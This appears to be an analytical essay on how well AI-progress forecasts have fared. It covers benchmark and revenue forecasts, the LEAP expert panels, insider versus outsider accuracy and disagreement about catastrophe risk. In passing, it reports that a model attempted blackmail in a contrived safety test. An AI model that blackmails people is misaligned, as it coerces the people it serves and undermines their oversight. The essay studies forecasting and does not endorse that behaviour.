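| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
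| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 886% |

The five benchmark figures average almost exactly 100%, but these forecasters weren't typical outsiders. AI Digest recruited them mainly through X and its newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

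The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys about once a month, has a broader membership. In its second wave, in August and September 2025, 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public responded, according to the institute's *Wave 2* (2025). Most of the questions concern 2030 or later, but actual results have already exceeded some of the forecasts.

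In the fourth wave, in late 2025, the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% almost at once. A reader commented that there were only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had solved three between them. With so few problems, a 95% interval for GPT-5.2's underlying success rate runs from 12% to 62%, so the forecast may have been off by less than five years.

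The survey's eighth wave ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and asked how long a software task AI could complete 80% of the time (a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%). The best published figure was then 1.5 hours. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and superforecasters expected 3.5, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview.

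### Forecasts nobody can score yet

Most forecasts of the outcomes people worry about are still open. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. AGI here means a system that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all economically useful non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost. If the panel does reach that agreement, the median expert expects it in 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

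Prediction markets and models based on computing power give earlier dates, with central estimates in the 2030s, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Some of the gap arises because the forecasts use different definitions.

LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026, included a question about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The table combines figures from two 2026 papers by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* and *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*. The second paper introduced AIRO, a dashboard that reports the median forecast of four leading AI models on a similar question.

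| Forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Median expert, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Four AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The experts thought smaller disasters were much more likely. They gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public gave 35%.

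The site Metaculus lets anyone submit forecasts on AI capabilities and catastrophe. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) counted 111 AI questions that a funder had commissioned there in 2019, of which 69 had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. Forecasts of an AI catastrophe, on Metaculus or anywhere else, have no useful score, because the absence of a catastrophe so far fits a forecast of 0.3% by 2030 about as well as one of 3%.

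### Whether insiders forecast better

If hidden evidence caused the public's errors, people who had that evidence should have done better on the same questions. No published study has scored frontier company staff and outsiders on the same questions, so the available evidence is indirect.

LEAP's second wave surveyed 277 experts: 57 from industry, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the professions' forecasts. This counts only slightly against hidden evidence as an explanation for how public forecasts have fared, because people who work in industry don't necessarily have access to a frontier company's unreleased models. If ten of the 57 had access, their answers could differ greatly from everyone else's without moving the industry group's median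 much.

The institute may soon be able to do better. The second wave included a question on whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026 AI helped to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Comparing the industry and academic answers to that question would be informative, especially with separate results for staff at companies with strong unreleased models.

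Even in 2025, LEAP's experts expected far less than AI company leaders were predicting, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). A few of the leaders' predictions have reached their target dates.

In March 2025 Dario Amodei said he expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months, and that it might write essentially all of it within twelve. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took this to mean code at Anthropic, and concluded that even there it hadn't come true seven months later. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune, 2026). If Cherny was right, Amodei's twelve-month forecast came true, at least at Anthropic. But his six-month forecast was off by months, even though he had as good a view of Anthropic's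 programming as anyone.

*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had settled five predictions by September, and only one, about the Mathematical Olympiad, was correct. The four misses include Amodei's 90%, Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its hit rate is weak evidence about insiders in general, but all three leaders expected these developments too soon.

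Former insiders have made more detailed forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI automates AI research during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by members of the same team, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario predicted a top SWE-bench Verified score of 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. It also overestimated how much AI would speed up AI research. Most of its qualitative predictions were on schedule. Self-assessments deserve some suspicion, but this one published its data and found the scenario wrong on the main question.

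Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee, predicted in a 2024 essay that AGI would arrive by 2027. A two-year scorecard, *Situational Awareness* (2026), judged three of his major predictions on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to grade. The wrong prediction was that open-source models would fade, so he overestimated how far the closed companies would pull ahead, even though he had worked inside a frontier company.

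Outsiders in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress, while these insiders mostly overestimated it. Better evidence should make errors smaller, not reverse them. Selection must explain part of the contrast, since journalists rarely quote company employees who expect a year of ordinary progress. But hidden evidence doesn't always point to faster progress. Buck Shlegeris thinks OpenAI staff learned long before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks wouldn't be enough for massive gains. An outsider who knew this might have forecast slower progress.

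### Whether errors were larger where companies held the facts

Revenue is the strongest example of a forecasting error that hidden evidence could explain. Of the measures that grew faster than AI Digest's forecasters expected, they underestimated revenue most, and private companies don't have to publish it. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true figure at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

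The median forecaster expected revenue to grow by a factor of 3.4. Applying that growth to $6.4 billion instead of the stale figure gives $21.8 billion rather than $16 billion, which closes about 40% of the gap to the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the error came from underestimating growth during 2025, which nobody had seen when the survey began. Outsiders could still have guessed it. *AI 2027* predicted annualised revenue of $18 billion for OpenAI, and the company reached about $20 billion.

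Forecasters also made large errors where nothing was hidden. The worst error in AI Digest's survey was about public opinion, which anyone can follow in the polls. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Those errors are far larger than the ones about AI, and they overestimated progress.

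Some forecasters went wrong by expecting more secrecy than there was. The median forecast for Cybench scores was much too low, partly because many respondents thought companies would avoid reporting high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Some gave a similar reason for doubting that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median probability was 30%, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI thinks the larger mistake was that respondents didn't expect models to give non-experts meaningful help with biology.

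The Forecasting Research Institute found the same blind spot in a study of 46 biosecurity experts and 22 top forecasters. Most of the experts thought AI wouldn't cross one critical threshold until after 2030, but it crossed it in early 2025. They were wrong about what AI could already do, and better testing of existing models could have corrected that.

The 2022 tournament overlapped with the seven months between GPT-4's pretraining and its release. OpenAI's staff could probably have forecast MMLU results much better than anyone outside. They had less of an advantage on the Mathematical Olympiad, because AI succeeded there with reasoning models, and OpenAI had no early version of its first one until late 2023. The forecasts ran to mid-2025, about 32 months ahead. A seven-month lead covers roughly a fifth of that period, and the evidence from the rest did not exist yet.

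Hidden evidence should therefore matter most for short-term forecasts of the best model's ability. In a recent example, AIRO's AI models forecast on September 10, 2026, that the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on March 10, 2027, would be 176. Anthropic later reported that in August it already had an unreleased model that scored 175.8 on the company's own version of the index. By early December, three months before the forecast date, two released models had passed 176 on that version. The two versions of the index may differ by a few points, which would change the details, but AIRO's models appear to have forecast for March a level of ability that Anthropic had already reached in August.

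The five 2025 benchmarks are too few to show whether this is typical. A public lag of 2.5 months equals about 21% of a year's progress, so we would expect forecasters who ignored it to underestimate the year's progress by about that much. On average, they predicted the right amount. But the errors on individual benchmarks had a standard deviation of 46% of a year's progress, so five results could easily fail to reveal a 21% effect. It would take about 20 benchmarks to see it clearly.

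### Whether forecasts jumped when evidence came out

The biggest recorded jump in forecasts followed the release of products rather than documents. Two large surveys of AI researchers, in 2022 and 2023, asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer became 13 years earlier, moving to 2047. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the surveys. By the time of the first survey or soon after it, OpenAI already had much of what later surprised the researchers, so hidden evidence probably explains some of the change. But the researchers also saw what ordinary people did with a chatbot, and that surprised OpenAI too.

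Changes since then have been smaller. LEAP asked the same question in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026, after Anthropic published its card for Mythos Preview. Participants rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average hardly changed. Publicly visible AI progress over those nine months could explain all of these changes, even if the Mythos card had no effect.

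The AI Futures Project explains its revisions, which makes them easier to interpret. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has reached this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The first reason the organization gave was its switch to METR's revised time-horizon measurements, which were public. The next update came after the spring's disclosures, including the Mythos card and METR's report on four companies' internal models. The forecast dates moved only slightly earlier, though the AI Futures Project felt somewhat more confident in them.

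METR's November assessment of Anthropic changed some minds, as Ajeya Cotra's reaction showed, but individual commentators' reactions are no substitute for a panel's forecasts. LEAP's newest published wave ended on July 7, before the August risk report, the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, METR's assessment and the loss curves. No panel has published forecasts from both before and after those disclosures, so there are no data on how forecasters responded to the most important releases of private evidence in 2026. AIRO regularly asks AI models the same questions and could supply some data, though these would show changes in the models' answers rather than in people's.

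### Slow updating and base rates

Public trends alone would have improved many of the forecasts. In the eighth wave of LEAP, the experts' median forecast implied that the 80% time horizon would double about every seven months. METR had published that rate in 2025 as the average for the previous six years, but progress had since sped up. If the 80% horizon instead doubled every 3.6 months, the rate METR later found for its usual measure, it would grow from 1.5 hours in April to about 7.5 hours at the end of the year, more than twice what the experts expected.

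Hidden evidence contributed here too. Anthropic's staff were already using Mythos Preview, so a model with a horizon of about three hours existed before the survey. But Anthropic published its test results for the model about two weeks before the survey opened, so experts who read them could have raised their forecasts before METR measured the horizon.

The 2022 tournament allows a more general check. Individual forecasters failed to beat an algorithm that extrapolated current trends, or another that assumed nothing would change. The median of their forecasts may have beaten the second algorithm but not the first. Neither algorithm had access to private evidence, so forecasters did worse than extrapolation on those questions because of how they used public information.

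The no-change algorithm did well because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. Starting from base rates, or how often similar things have happened before, works well for most subjects. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* reports that, across about a million resolved questions on four platforms, collective forecasts generally matched how often events occurred, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. But when progress accelerates, relying on base rates leads people to expect results too late. That could explain why superforecasters, who rely on base rates more than most, gave the lowest probabilities to the AI results of 2025, though it can't explain why they were too optimistic about carbon capture.

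Superforecasters may have learned from this. In the eighth wave, they expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the date experts forecast.

### Questions that mean different things

Some apparent forecasting errors come from the questions. In its first wave, LEAP described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked panellists what share of the panel would later choose each description. The Forecasting Research Institute initially reported the answers as the probabilities of the three scenarios, then corrected this after readers objected, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. The two quantities can differ widely. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and thinks everyone will recognise it if it happens, should expect the share choosing it to be near 100% or near zero.

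The scenarios also gave no suitable answer to panellists who expected slower progress than the "slow" scenario described. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that this scenario included household robots that would meet the criteria of a Metaculus question, and Metaculus forecasters didn't expect such robots until mid-2032.

A narrow definition can also make a forecast count as a miss when something close to it happens. The median expert in the ninth wave gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict an AI system's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic had already released both models, so the order didn't count as restricting an initial release.

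AI progress is hard to measure even when a forecasting question is well written. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast capability milestones and became an audit of the data. It argues that a forecast date means little unless the observations behind it are comparable over time and the stated uncertainty allows for changes in the tests. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about a benchmark score because the benchmark changed. More disclosure by companies would help only if they kept running the same tests.

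### The same evidence, different risks

Disagreement about catastrophe is the hardest to attribute to hidden evidence, because researchers have asked people what they would think if they had that evidence. In a 2025 pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR questioned eight people with experience of AI research or forecasting and ten superforecasters. The main question, described in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, was whether AI would progress as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. METR measured progress by effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in methods.

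The median expert gave this threefold acceleration a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%, so a single hypothetical test result removed most of the gap between the two groups. Such a result would probably appear first inside a company, and publishing it could plausibly help outsiders agree on the pace of progress.

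Even if experts and superforecasters agreed on how much AI progress would accelerate, they would still disagree about the consequences. METR also asked them about four extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID or a halving of the world's energy use within a year. The experts' median was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. Experts generally took the acceleration to imply AGI. Superforecasters were split on that, and expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes. There were only 18 participants, and some differed by several orders of magnitude, so the exact medians could easily change with a different sample, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

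A longer exercise had a similar result. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

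Probability theory explains why the two groups remain so far apart after seeing the same evidence. Suppose both see a test result that is five times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. The sceptics should go from 0.12% to 0.6%, and the concerned group from 20% to 56%. Both updates are correct, but they widen the gap in percentage points. To bring the sceptics to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely in the dangerous world. Few safety tests are that decisive, and people also disagree about how much each one shows. For example, if a model attempts blackmail in a contrived test, one reader may see a warning and another may attribute the behaviour to the test's design.

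LEAP's figures suggest that experts' estimates of catastrophe depend little on the speed of progress. If private evidence proved that progress would be rapid, the median expert's estimate for 2050 would rise from 2% to 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts the panel's estimates with Amodei's 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. Extinction is a more extreme outcome than the one the panel considered, yet the panel's estimate would still be far below his. The experts were similarly cautious about benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050, assuming AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Publishing a company's benchmark score won't change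 the minds of people who expect a world with such AI to look fairly ordinary.

AI models' forecasts also differ. AIRO's four forecasts of the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, and no company's private files are known to have influenced any of them.

A good record on short-term questions also doesn't show whom to believe about long-term risk. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk.

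### Why insider forecasts are a poor benchmark

The insider probability *q* in the earlier examples belongs to a careful reasoner who has seen everything, but real insiders aren't a random sample of careful reasoners. Someone who thinks AI progress is about to stall has little reason to join a company betting on continued progress, so staff probably expected fast progress before they saw any private evidence. This kind of selection can be strong even without inside access. For example, three-quarters of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey gave more than a 10% chance that AI surpassing humans at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome.

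Departures create a second bias. Suppose half of a company's 100 researchers put the risk of catastrophe at 5% and half at 25%, an average of 15%. If half of the more worried researchers resign, the average among those who remain falls to about 12%, while those who left, who can now speak more freely, all say 25%. An outsider who asked only one of these groups would misjudge what the whole staff had concluded from the company's evidence. Nobody has published the figures needed to correct for this at a real company.

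Financial interest is harder to allow for because it can push a forecast either way. Amodei's prediction about code concerned a product his company sells, and most employees own shares whose value depends on rapid progress. A high estimate of risk could hurt sales, or it could support rules that the company wants. Leaders also have reason to avoid giving numbers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, said that a high-status forecaster can at best "tie" and more often risks losing status by being wrong, according to Harvard Kennedy School's *How should policymakers use forecasting*. Public numbers may therefore come disproportionately from leaders who are unusually confident or have something to promote.

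Insiders can also influence the outcomes they forecast. Anthropic's managers can tell engineers to write more of their code with Claude, and OpenAI's staff decide when a model's risk rating goes from "medium" to "high". They could predict these outcomes accurately without knowing more than outsiders about how dangerous the models are.
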